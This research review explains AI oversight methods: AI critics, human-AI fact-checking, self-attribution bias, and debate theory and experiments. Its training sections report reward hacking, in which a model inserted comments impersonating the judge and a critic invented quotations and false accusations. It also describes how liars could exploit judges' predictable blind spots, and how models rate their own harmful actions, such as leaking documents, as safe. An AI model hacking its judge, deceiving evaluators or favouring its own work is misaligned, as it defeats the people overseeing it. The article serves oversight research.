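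The best critique length depends on how much trouble a false alarm causes. Suppose 200 of 1,000 programs have a serious bug. Short critiques identify it in 50% of those programs and report a nonexistent one in 10% of the other 800, while long critiques identify it in 70% and report a nonexistent one in 40%. The long critiques catch 40 more bugs but raise 240 more false alarms. If a reviewer takes five minutes to dismiss each false alarm, each extra bug caught takes half an hour, which is worthwhile for banking software but too long for a throwaway script. A reviewer who can't tell that an alarm is false may also try to fix code that already works.

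The teams achieved a better balance than CriticGPT did at any setting, so the human reviewers were useful even though they didn't find more bugs. (A second AI could criticise the critique, but someone would then have to judge the second AI.)

McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training examples, mostly not code, that a human rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person who could see the critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second rater judged "flawless" answers that harshly only 6% of the time. This comparison overstates how much the critiques helped people notice problems, because the 24% comes only from answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Flagging suspicious answers is useful, but in about three-quarters of cases the second person didn't agree that the problem was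 serious.

The models are now obsolete, so today's AI reviewers may be much better, but they also have to review code that is longer and more complicated than these short programs. At the software company studied by He and colleagues, developers did not reverse a larger share of code changes after automated reviews became common. This is mildly reassuring, but the study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it how many faults the automated reviews caught.

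### Sending people only the doubtful cases

CriticGPT's reviewers looked at every program, whereas the Google DeepMind study by Jain and colleagues tested whether people could improve on an AI more accurate than they were by checking only the cases where it was unsure. The AI, a fact-checker, split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected quotations, explained what they showed, and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and discarded badly formatted results. They used the most common verdict as its answer and the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

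They accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority vote of several human raters:

| Who decided | Accuracy on 1,918 sentences |
|---|---|
| Individual raters | 75.1% |
| Majority vote of raters | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with raters deciding the doubtful cases | 89.3% |
| The same, with raters also seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

On the 280 doubtful sentences, the unaided raters' majority vote got about 30 more right than the AI did, which accounts for the rise from 87.7% to 89.3%. When raters also saw the AI's evidence, their majority vote got about 37 more right than the unaided vote.

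The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, so the gain may be smaller on new sentences, though a range of thresholds worked. Like the selective bonus that Holstein and colleagues tested, the method works only if the AI's confidence predicts its errors well.

### Why evidence worked better than verdicts

Before they arrived at showing evidence alone, Jain and colleagues tested nine kinds of help on the doubtful sentences, with a different group of raters for each and a tenth group working unaided. The most informative comparison is between showing only the search results and selected quotations, and adding the AI's reasoning and verdicts:

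| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| Also reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% (calculated) | 69.8% |

When the AI was right, its reasoning and verdicts helped people most, and evidence alone helped less. When the AI was wrong, its reasoning and verdicts misled people, but evidence alone did no detectable harm. One likely reason is that an AI can find a useful source but draw the wrong conclusion from it, and someone who sees only the quotation can still reach the right conclusion. A program had also checked that the quotations matched the search results word for word.

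The selection of quotations seems to matter too. Raters who saw only the search results took the longest but were right 68.7% of the time, hardly better than unaided raters. Even when the AI's verdict came with its confidence, raters did significantly worse than unaided raters on sentences the AI had got wrong.

The best kind of help depends on how often the AI is right. If the accuracies in the table stayed the same, adding reasoning and verdicts would beat evidence alone whenever the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. The AI was right less often than that on the doubtful sentences, so evidence alone did better there. It was right more often on the full set, so adding verdicts would help people more, but accepting every verdict unchecked would work even better. Designers therefore need to decide which cases people will see before choosing what help to give them.

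The evidence that verdicts mislead people is stronger than the evidence that quotations help. The harm from verdicts was large and highly significant, and it appeared again when the researchers paid raters a bonus for accuracy. The benefit of quotations was significant at p = 0.023, but this was one of nine comparisons with the unaided group. If no kind of help had any effect, at least one of nine independent comparisons would still look this strong about 19% of the time. Quotations were also not significantly better than most other kinds of help.

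### Help lost its value as raters improved

Jain and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the same pool of raters, who had more practice. Individual raters' unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the doubtful sentences, quotations no longer significantly affected accuracy, and showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%.

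Practised raters had probably learned to find good sources themselves, so the AI's quotations added little. They were also now right more often, so the AI's verdicts could lead them to change more right answers to wrong ones. Some of the apparent improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out.

Practice may also have contributed to the 91.3% result, because people from all the earlier rounds could take part in the round that produced it. In the final round, practised raters brought the combined accuracy to 90.3% without help and 90.5% with quotations. That round had fewer ratings per sentence, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the rise from 89.3% to 91.3% came from practice. Organisations that give their reviewers an AI assistant should therefore test the assistant again once the reviewers are experienced.

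### Can a model criticise its own work?

People who write something with a chatbot often ask the same chatbot to check it. This can work in principle, because recognising an error may be easier than avoiding it. Saunders and colleagues found that people spotted fewer flaws in summaries written by larger models, but that larger models were also better at criticising their own flawed summaries. The trend was less consistent on artificial tasks such as addition and sorting words alphabetically, and the researchers saw no strong reason to expect it to hold in general.

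A model's evaluation can depend on how the user asks for it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten language models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as changing code and forwarding emails. In one version, the user presented the action in a new conversation. In the others, the action appeared in the model's own earlier reply, or the model produced and rated it in a single reply. Models tended to rate the same action as more correct or less risky when the conversation implied that they had taken it, a tendency the researchers call *self-attribution bias*.

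The bias was worst for bad work. In one test, models wrote code to fix problems in real software projects and then rated it. A randomly chosen working fix had a 99% chance of being rated above a randomly chosen failed one when the model rated them in a new conversation, 92% when the code was in the model's previous reply, and 89% when the model rated the code in the same reply. In another test, models were five times as likely to approve code that followed malicious instructions hidden in a project's files. One model sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Giving models more room to reason before answering did not consistently reduce the bias.

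Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect. The bias came mainly from where the code appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually written the code. Developers who test an AI reviewer on a fixed collection of other people's code will therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own.

Given these results, an easy precaution is to paste the finished work into a new conversation and ask for faults there. Users would have to repeat any requirements, because the new conversation won't contain their earlier instructions. This also won't reveal faults that the model doesn't recognise in any context. The experiment tested only work that the model produced alone, so the bias may be weaker for a text that a person has heavily edited.

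### Judging the critique instead of the work

Another risk is that people who use AI critiques to save time will read the critique and not the work. In *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026) tested a form of peer review in which an AI writes the critique and people decide what rating it justifies. They used a single paper that a machine-learning conference had rejected. ChatGPT 5.1 criticised the paper without rating it, and four researchers then each rated it based on the critique.

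| Who rated the paper | Ratings (out of 10) |
|---|---|
| Four original reviewers | 3, 6, 6, 8 |
| Four researchers supervising the AI's critique | 5, 5, 5, 6 |
| AI, inferring ratings from the original reviews | 6, 8, 6, 8 |
| AI, judging from its own critique | 8 |

All four supervisors found the task easier than an ordinary review, and three thought it improved the quality of their judgement. Only two looked at the paper itself, and one of them thought the method reduced quality and worried that the AI's critique might be biased.

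The supervisors agreed with each other much more than the original reviewers had, but they had all read the same critique. Wang and colleagues suggest that its long list of strengths and weaknesses may have drawn everyone towards a middling score. If the critique had missed a fatal error, the supervisors who didn't open the paper could not have found it, and they would probably still have agreed.

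The AI found problems in all four human reviews but none in its own critique, which Wang and colleagues see as a possible sign of self-preference. But the AI also inferred higher ratings from two of the human reviews than the reviewers had given, so its rating of 8 may partly reflect a general tendency to rate generously. The study covered only one paper and four supervisors, with no ground truth for the paper's quality, so it can't show whether the AI favored its own critique or whether supervising a critique produces better decisions than reading the paper.

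Wang and colleagues also describe a safer role for AI, which a conference tried on a large scale in 2025. People wrote the reviews, and an AI gave them feedback on problems such as vague comments and misunderstandings of the paper. The reviewers still had to form their own view of the paper before the AI commented.

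## How is debate meant to make honest argument win?

A critique can be wrong too, and an evaluator who can't check the work may be unable to check the critique either. *Debate* is meant to solve this by having the two sides answer each other until they disagree about something simple enough for the evaluator, here called the *judge*, to settle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train AI systems on questions that people can't judge directly.

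Throughout this section, the judge rules on answers that AI systems produced alone, so none of the work tests how people judge outputs they helped to make. In most of the experiments, the judge is a weaker AI model.

### The rules of the game

Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making short statements. A judge decides which of them said the most useful true things. The game is *zero-sum*, meaning that one side wins exactly what the other loses, so each side gains by exposing weaknesses in the other's case. Developers would train a model by having it play against itself many times. It could then answer questions without a debate.

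In one example, someone asks two AI systems where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the person's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. Each picks the strongest available reply instead of listing everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches and temperatures, so the debate follows a single path through a huge tree of possible arguments. If both play well, that path is evidence about the whole tree, just as the score of one game of Go lets a beginner guess which of two professionals is better.

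The proposal rests on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hold that experiments must establish this for each kind of question. Their rules don't force either system to lie, because both may give the same answer.

### Finding one wrong row in 1,024

Suppose Alice says that the 1,024 rows of a ledger add up to £512,900, when the true total is £512,000. The judge has no time to add up the rows. Bob disputes the total, so Alice has to state a total for each half. The judge will notice if her two figures don't add up to £512,900. If they do, at least one must be wrong, because the correct figures add up to £512,000. Say she gives £250,000 for the top half, which is right, and £262,900 for the bottom half, which should be £262,000. Bob has added up the rows, so he disputes the bottom half, and Alice has to split that too.

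After ten halvings, the dispute is about one row. Alice is now committed to £940 for a row that reads £40, so Bob wins when the judge looks at it. The judge has done ten additions and read one row. If Alice had given the correct total and subtotals, Bob could only have led the judge to a row that matched her figure. Her best strategy is therefore to tell the truth from the start. Irving and colleagues use the same halving method to count prime numbers.

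The method works only if Alice can't change her figures later. An experiment with images of handwritten digits showed how much such commitments help. The judge was a small image classifier that could see only six pixels of each image. When the pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. The researchers had two programs take turns choosing pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The honest program won 88.9% of the time when the liar had to name its digit in advance, but only 74.4% when the liar could win with any wrong guess by the judge.

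### What the complexity result claims

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised debate. The judge is a program H that runs in *polynomial time*, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, H can answer only questions it can work out at that speed. If an AI system supplies a solution, H can also settle questions whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, as in a sudoku. Debate adds replies. If Alice makes one statement x and Bob makes one reply y, Alice can win the argument for "yes" on question q when

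there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = yes.

Each further exchange adds another "there is" and "for every". If the number of exchanges can grow polynomially with the question's length, debate can settle every problem in *PSPACE*, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. These include finding perfect play in a Go game of limited length and counting collections too large for anyone to go through.

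The theorem assumes that the judge applies its rule without error and that the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. No person or language model meets these conditions, and Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy. The analogy also fits some questions badly. In a simulation that involves chance, for example, a dishonest debater could choose the random events so that every step looks plausible but the final outcome is extremely unlikely.

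### How little the judge has to read

In the ledger example, the judge read very little. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how far this saving extends. Computer scientists can break a yes-or-no calculation into simple steps that each combine two earlier results. Alice writes down the result of every step, and Bob points to one that doesn't follow from its inputs. The judge reads which step Bob has named, then three bits: the result of that step and its two inputs. For a calculation with s steps, the judge reads at most

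log₂(s) + 3 bits.

That is 23 bits for a million steps and 43 for a trillion. For a question with a million bits of input, the minimum is roughly 20 if the answer depends on all the input. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 is enough however complex the problem, but their formula allows more for longer calculations.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) treats human judgement as a source of yes-or-no answers and aims to design debates that consult it as rarely as possible. The proof assumes debaters of unlimited power, and the researchers leave open whether debates between real language models can consult human judgement so rarely. A bit of a transcript is also much easier to judge than whether a surgeon's reasoning is sound.

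### Flaws that neither side can find

Bob won the ledger debate because he could add up the rows. Suppose he knows from a bank statement that the total is wrong, but can only guess which half contains the error each time the ledger is split. If one row is wrong, he has to guess correctly all ten times, so his chance of finding it is 1 in 1,024.

This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*, which Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described in 2020. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose naturally in earlier experiments, and gives an example in which Alice claims that a huge number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number isn't prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice divides the smaller numbers into ranges and claims that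 none contains a factor. At least one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Alice keeps dividing whichever range Bob challenges until the judge checks a single number, which almost certainly isn't a factor.

The judge can't side with Bob whenever he claims there is an error but can't find it, because a dishonest Bob could say that about any sound argument. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) presents a form of debate that the honest side can win with limited computing power. However, the debaters have to write out the whole argument in steps a person could check. For a large program, that would mean explaining how and why every piece of the code works.

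### Estimating the parts instead of finding the flaw

In *prover-estimator debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change Bob's task. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each subclaim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks Bob got wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. The debate moves on to that subclaim, which she breaks up in turn, and this repeats until they reach something a human can judge.

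Suppose Alice supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He has now rejected the conclusion while giving each subclaim a 90% chance of being true. Alice can say that 90% is too low for one of them. Ignoring how the protocol scales rewards between rounds, she gains 0.1 if the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she earns

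0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

She therefore gains nothing from hiding a flaw so well that she can't find it herself. If all ten subclaims were true and she knew it, she would gain 0.1 every time.

Bob can also use probabilities dishonestly. Suppose Alice's conclusion is true and depends on all ten subclaims. Bob says there is a 50% chance that exactly one is false, which gives the true conclusion only a 50% chance. Each subclaim still has a 95% chance of being true, which is nearly right, so Alice can gain only 0.05 by challenging one.

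An honest Alice is therefore guaranteed to win only if her argument is *stable*. This means that if each subclaim has at most a chance ε of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance ρ × ε of being wrong, where ρ is a fixed number. In the example, ρ is 10. Arguments that combine many pieces of evidence can be more stable. If 40 out of 60 studies found that a drug works, ten of the 40 would have to be wrong before the majority disappeared, so ρ is 4. It would still be 4 with 400 out of 600 studies.

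If Alice can find only unstable arguments for a true conclusion, the protocol rejects the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider this the safe way to fail, since an honest Bob can still defeat false conclusions. But the guarantee for an honest Alice is weak even when her argument is stable. With d levels of subclaims, her guaranteed average reward is 1/ρ^(d+1), which is about 0.0002 for ρ = 4 and d = 5. Such a small advantage may be hard to detect in training. The limit on Bob's computation also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to split her claims into only a few parts at a time.

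The main theorem in an earlier version of the paper was wrong because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 revision corrects it.

### Judges with predictable blind spots

These guarantees all assume a reliable judge. Suppose the judge misreads ten of the 1,024 rows in the ledger. An honest mistake by Alice has only about a 1% chance of falling on one of them. But if Alice is lying and knows which rows the judge misreads, she can put the false figure in one of them every time. A judge who reads 99% of the rows correctly could therefore be fooled by a liar in every debate. Alice couldn't do this if the judge's mistakes were random, because she wouldn't know where to put the false figure.

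*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that Voudouris and colleagues (2026) showed that systematic errors like these could let dishonest debaters win, and suggested diverse juries as a possible remedy. When three judges misread different rows, at least two of them read any given row correctly, so a majority vote corrects the error. Three copies of one model will probably misread the same rows, so a vote won't help.

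Carro and colleagues tested panels of AI judges, prompting some to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. In panels of seven that all used the same model, outvoted judges abandoned a correct answer 16.5% of the time and a wrong answer 8.6% of the time. In mixed panels, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, so discussion favored correct answers. The mixed panels combined different models with different personas, so it is unclear which made the difference. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three.

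Human judges have exploitable weaknesses too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that rhetorical tricks shifted verdicts among 369 judges by 8.6 percentage points towards whichever side used them.

### Does truth earn more than deception?

The obvious way to test debate is to measure how often the judge is right. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, object that a judge who believes everything would do well on this measure whenever the AI happened to be truthful. That judge is simply deferring, and would have believed a lie just as readily. For training, it matters more whether an AI system earns more by telling the truth than by lying. They measure this with the *agent score difference*:

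ASD = ln(p_true) − ln(p_false).

Here p_true is the probability the judge assigns to the true answer when the AI argues for it, and p_false is the probability the judge assigns to the false answer when the AI argues for it. These come from separate runs, so they don't have to add up to 1. If they are 0.8 and 0.6, the ASD is about 0.29, and the AI scores higher by telling the truth. For the judge who believes everything, both are 1 and the ASD is zero. A negative ASD means the AI scores higher by lying.

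In a small demonstration, Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues gave AI debaters 100 school maths problems, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Using a version of ASD based on Brier scores, they found that debate scored highest of the methods they tested. Consultancy, in which the judge questions a single adviser, scored lower than having the judge answer alone.

The measure assumes that a model lies as skilfully when researchers tell it to as it would if it had learned to lie by itself. The ASD is also an average, so it may look good when honesty scores higher on 90 questions and lying scores higher on ten, but a system that can tell the questions apart still has a reason to lie on the ten.

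### When a critic helps an AI judge

Developers need to know whether debate makes a judge's verdicts more accurate before they use it to train a model. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested this with programming problems and visual logic puzzles. One copy of a model wrote an answer and argued for it, and another copy, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was right. The table shows how much adding the critic improved the judge's score. The score is the average of the judge's accuracy on right answers and its accuracy on wrong answers, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

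| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in score (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the three pairs that improved, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right answers about as often as before. In the deference test's terms, the critic raised d and left f roughly unchanged.

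Elasky and colleagues found that the critic helped only when it was both better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and paired with a judge that checked its claims instead of just summarising them. They tested five pairs, so this is more a hypothesis than a rule. Leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so the judges benefited from a single independent critique, not from the long exchange that the theory depends on.

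### Training debaters to win

Debate is mainly a proposed training method, and the results of training with it are mixed. Arnesen and colleagues (2024) trained models to debate reading-comprehension questions against copies of themselves, and their judge became more accurate. Wells and colleagues (2026) trained models on maths problems with a weaker AI judge. The models solved more problems, but the critic learned to win with false objections, an example of judge hacking.

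Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, describe both experiments and report a more encouraging one of their own. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), an AI judge replaces the human evaluator. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model from the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style maths problems, using the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. The model being trained played both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. The judge then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. If six votes went to Alice, she earned 0.75 and Bob earned 0.25. They knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

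When Alice was trained without Bob, her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or a critic, and by 60% of the way through training, almost every solution contained them. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. This resembles the way RLHF can make wrong answers more convincing to people.

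With Bob, the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer and Alice's accuracy didn't collapse. It peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when the researchers used the correct answers as the reward. The stability is more useful than the two extra points, because developers training a model on questions without known answers couldn't tell when its accuracy had peaked and they should stop.

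### The critic can hack the judge too

Bob gets a higher reward when the judge rejects Alice's solution, even if it is correct, in which case he has to mislead the judge to win. The original rules didn't create this problem, because both debaters could give the same answer. Kenton and colleagues instructed Bob to confirm correct solutions, but by late in training he rarely did.

In early runs, Bob wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favoured length. Limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words prevented this but left Bob less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably produce judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

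The judge was easier to fool when the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to 50 words. Bob then invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the problem. Giving Alice a rebuttal made this weaker judge more reliable and raised her accuracy, although she too resorted to capital letters and accusations. The rebuttal had not helped with the ordinary judge, which fits what Elasky and colleagues found without training. Replies may matter mainly when the judge can't check the critic's claims on its own.

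All these problems had answers that a program could check. Kenton and colleagues warn that an AI judge may find it much harder to tell sound reasoning from persuasive reasoning on questions of value or opinion.

They also rewarded Bob using the correct answers, to test whether he could learn to persuade the judge of the truth. He learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge. Refuting a lie may therefore be harder than was hoped in the original proposal, because the honest side has to find the flaw and then get a weaker judge to recognise it.

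## Do human judges get closer to the truth after a debate?

AI models judged most of the debates described so far. When people judged, the results ranged from no benefit to a gain of ten points or more, apparently depending on what the judges could see and what the researchers compared debate with. In all these experiments, people judged answers that someone else had supplied. Some judges already held a view on the question, which is the closest this research comes to an author judging their own work.

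### Short debates about stories

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested a very simple kind of debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*. They took questions about long stories from QuALITY, which Bowman and colleagues also used. Hired writers read each story and argued for one of two answers in at most 500 characters, backed by one to three quotations. Then 194 online workers had 90 seconds to choose the right answer.

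All the workers could scroll through the story. Some also saw the quotations, and others saw both the quotations and the arguments. Workers were most accurate when they saw the quotations without the arguments, and the arguments gave no clear benefit. Jain and colleagues' raters also did better with an AI's quotations than with both its quotations and its reasoning.

The arguments may have failed because neither writer had replied to the other. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) tested this by adding a round of counter-arguments. The researchers kept the better half of 32 judges, allowed them five minutes per judgement, and let them abstain. When judges saw only the story and quotations, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5% of the time. With the arguments and counter-arguments, they were right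 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7% of the time. When the researchers changed the incentives so that judges did better to abstain unless they were at least 75% sure, wrong answers fell to about 13% with or without the arguments. The arguments had no significant effect on accuracy under either set of incentives.

### Hiding the story from the judge

Debate first made human judges more accurate in an experiment where only the debaters could read the story. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), 19 people, including 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. Debaters could quote up to 250 characters of the story to the judge per turn, and the software marked these quotations as genuine. Judges could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

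Michael and colleagues compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser, the consultant, who argues for an assigned answer. That answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. The researchers also repeated both methods with GPT-4 in place of the human debaters and consultants.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar questions but stronger AI debaters. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a model chose the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with each other and explained their verdicts. Judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time.

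| Who argued | Judges right after debate | Judges right after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | 84% | 74% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | 78% | 80% |
| GPT-4 Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | 88% | 78% |

GPT-4 debated poorly, repeating quotations and rarely engaging with its opponent's points. It was also unconvincing when it argued for the wrong answer. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it argued for the right answer. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time.

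The ten-point gain with human debaters was only just significant (p = 0.04), and the researchers added consultancy four months after they had started collecting debates, so the comparison wasn't fully controlled. They also scored judges with a formula that penalises both overconfidence and delay:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

where p is the probability the judge finally gives the right answer and t is the number of times they asked for another round. A judge who says 50% and stops immediately scores −1. A judge who gives the right answer a probability of only 1% scores about −6.6, so a few confident mistakes are very costly. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 in consultancies with people. Although they were right in 74% of those consultancies, they would have scored better by saying 50% at the start.

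Judges made many of their mistakes in debates by giving too little attention to what the debaters had written. Of the roughly two dozen human debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% and stopped after a single round in 25%. In 46%, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. (Some debates had more than one of these problems.)

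### Why a hidden text makes the test easier

One of the QuALITY stories is about an alien ship carrying human captives. The question is whether the ship's main concern is to deliver them unharmed to its masters or to bounty hunters. Suppose one debater says that the story never mentions bounty hunters. The judge can't read the story to check this, but if it were false, the other debater could quote the line that mentions them. If the other debater doesn't, that is good evidence that the claim is true. This may be why judges in debates between people needed to see only 3.5% of the story on average.

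Debate works here because the judge lacks only the story's text, and a short quotation can supply the part they need. Someone judging a legal argument may read the whole statute and still not understand how it applies. Quoting the statute won't help them understand it, and if both lawyers sound plausible, the judge may be no better off after hearing them. Hiding the story also leaves more room for improvement, because the judges start with almost no knowledge of it.

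The hidden text may not explain the whole difference from the earlier experiments. Debates were also longer, and judges could ask questions in the experiment by Michael and colleagues. But according to Carro and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues tested AI judges in 2024 without hiding information from them, and debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly.

### What does beating a consultant prove?

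Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst-case version of RLHF, to see how well people cope with a persuasive adviser who is often wrong. Assigning the adviser the wrong answer half the time also makes the comparison with debate fair, because one of the two debaters always argues for the wrong answer.

However, the comparison with consultancy makes deference look worse than it usually is. A judge who always accepts the consultant's answer will be right 50% of the time, which is usually less often than someone who always accepts an ordinary chatbot's answer. An experiment can therefore show that debate beats consultancy without showing that it beats accepting the AI's own answer.

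Consultancy also gives the judge only one side of the argument. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen et al., 2024) also tested double consultancy, in which a separate consultant argues for each answer but neither replies to the other. On easier questions, an AI judge was right 82.5% of the time after debate, 82.2% after double consultancy and 73.5% after ordinary consultancy. On harder ones, the figures were 65.7%, 62.0% and 56.7%. Most of debate's lead over ordinary consultancy therefore came from hearing both sides, although the replies may have helped a little on the harder questions.

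### Judges with opinions about COVID-19

The judges in Michael and colleagues' experiment nearly always considered the two answers about equally likely before reading any arguments, but real evaluators often already have an opinion. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. They judged claims from a set of 121, one of which was that homemade cloth masks block fewer viral aerosols than surgical masks. Experts had checked the claims against scientific papers to establish which were true.

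Judges gave an answer, spent three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind:

| Judges | Right before → after debate | Right before → after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 56.0% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about seven points in both groups of judges. Rahman and colleagues report that it helped mainstream judges most, with an improvement of 15.2 points, but that figure is the gap between those judges' final accuracy after debate and after consultancy. The gap was wider for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy.

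The two groups also started with almost the same accuracy, so being a sceptic hardly affected how often someone misjudged these claims. This makes the experiment a fairly weak test of whether debate can overcome a false belief.

Judges who were more confident in a wrong first answer were less likely to change it after a debate. Of those who were less than 40% confident, 61.5% changed it, compared with 33.3% of those who were at least 70% confident. Consultancy corrected wrong answers about as often as debate at every level of confidence, but debate led far fewer judges to abandon right answers. Among the most confident judges, 13.1% abandoned a right answer after debate and 26.7% did after consultancy.

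Debate also improved judges' Brier score, from 0.335 after consultancy to 0.231. Someone who says 50% every time scores 0.25, so judges' stated confidence after a debate was only slightly more useful than having no opinion.

The results also allow a rough comparison with deference. When the consultant argued for the right answer, judges ended up right about 84% of the time. When it argued for the wrong one, they were right about 37% of the time. Suppose an AI adviser chose its own answer, was right 70% of the time, and judges responded to it in the same way. Their accuracy would be

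0.70 × 0.84 + 0.30 × 0.37 ≈ 0.70,

which is what judges achieved after debate. They would also score 70% by accepting everything the adviser said. Debate would therefore beat deference on these claims only if the AI were right less than about 70% of the time.

### Judges who start from a false belief

Carro and colleagues designed a stronger test of prior beliefs. They wrote a true and a false general statement about each of ten scientific and technological topics, for example that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably fly faster than sound. Participants chose the statement they believed. The researchers kept the numbers of people who chose true and false statements roughly equal, removing some responses at random where necessary.

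Participants then chose between two more specific statements. In one example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that the country lost interest after research suggested such flights weren't viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft don't exist is more likely to choose the false statement. After choosing, participants read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each person saw only one debate and was told not to look anything up. In the consultancy version, participants questioned one copy of the model instead.

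| What judges did | All judges right | Those with a true general belief | Those with a false general belief | Average confidence (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate (92 people) | 41.3% → 57.6% | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% | 58 → 68 |
| Debate, then a related question (89) | 50.6% → 58.4% | 73.2% → 70.7% | 31.3% → 47.9% | 53 → 57 |
| Consultancy (80) | 51.3% → 48.8% | 60.4% → 58.3% | 37.5% → 34.4% | 57 → 73 |

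The gain in the first row was significant (p = 0.028). Consultancy made people much more confident without making them more accurate.

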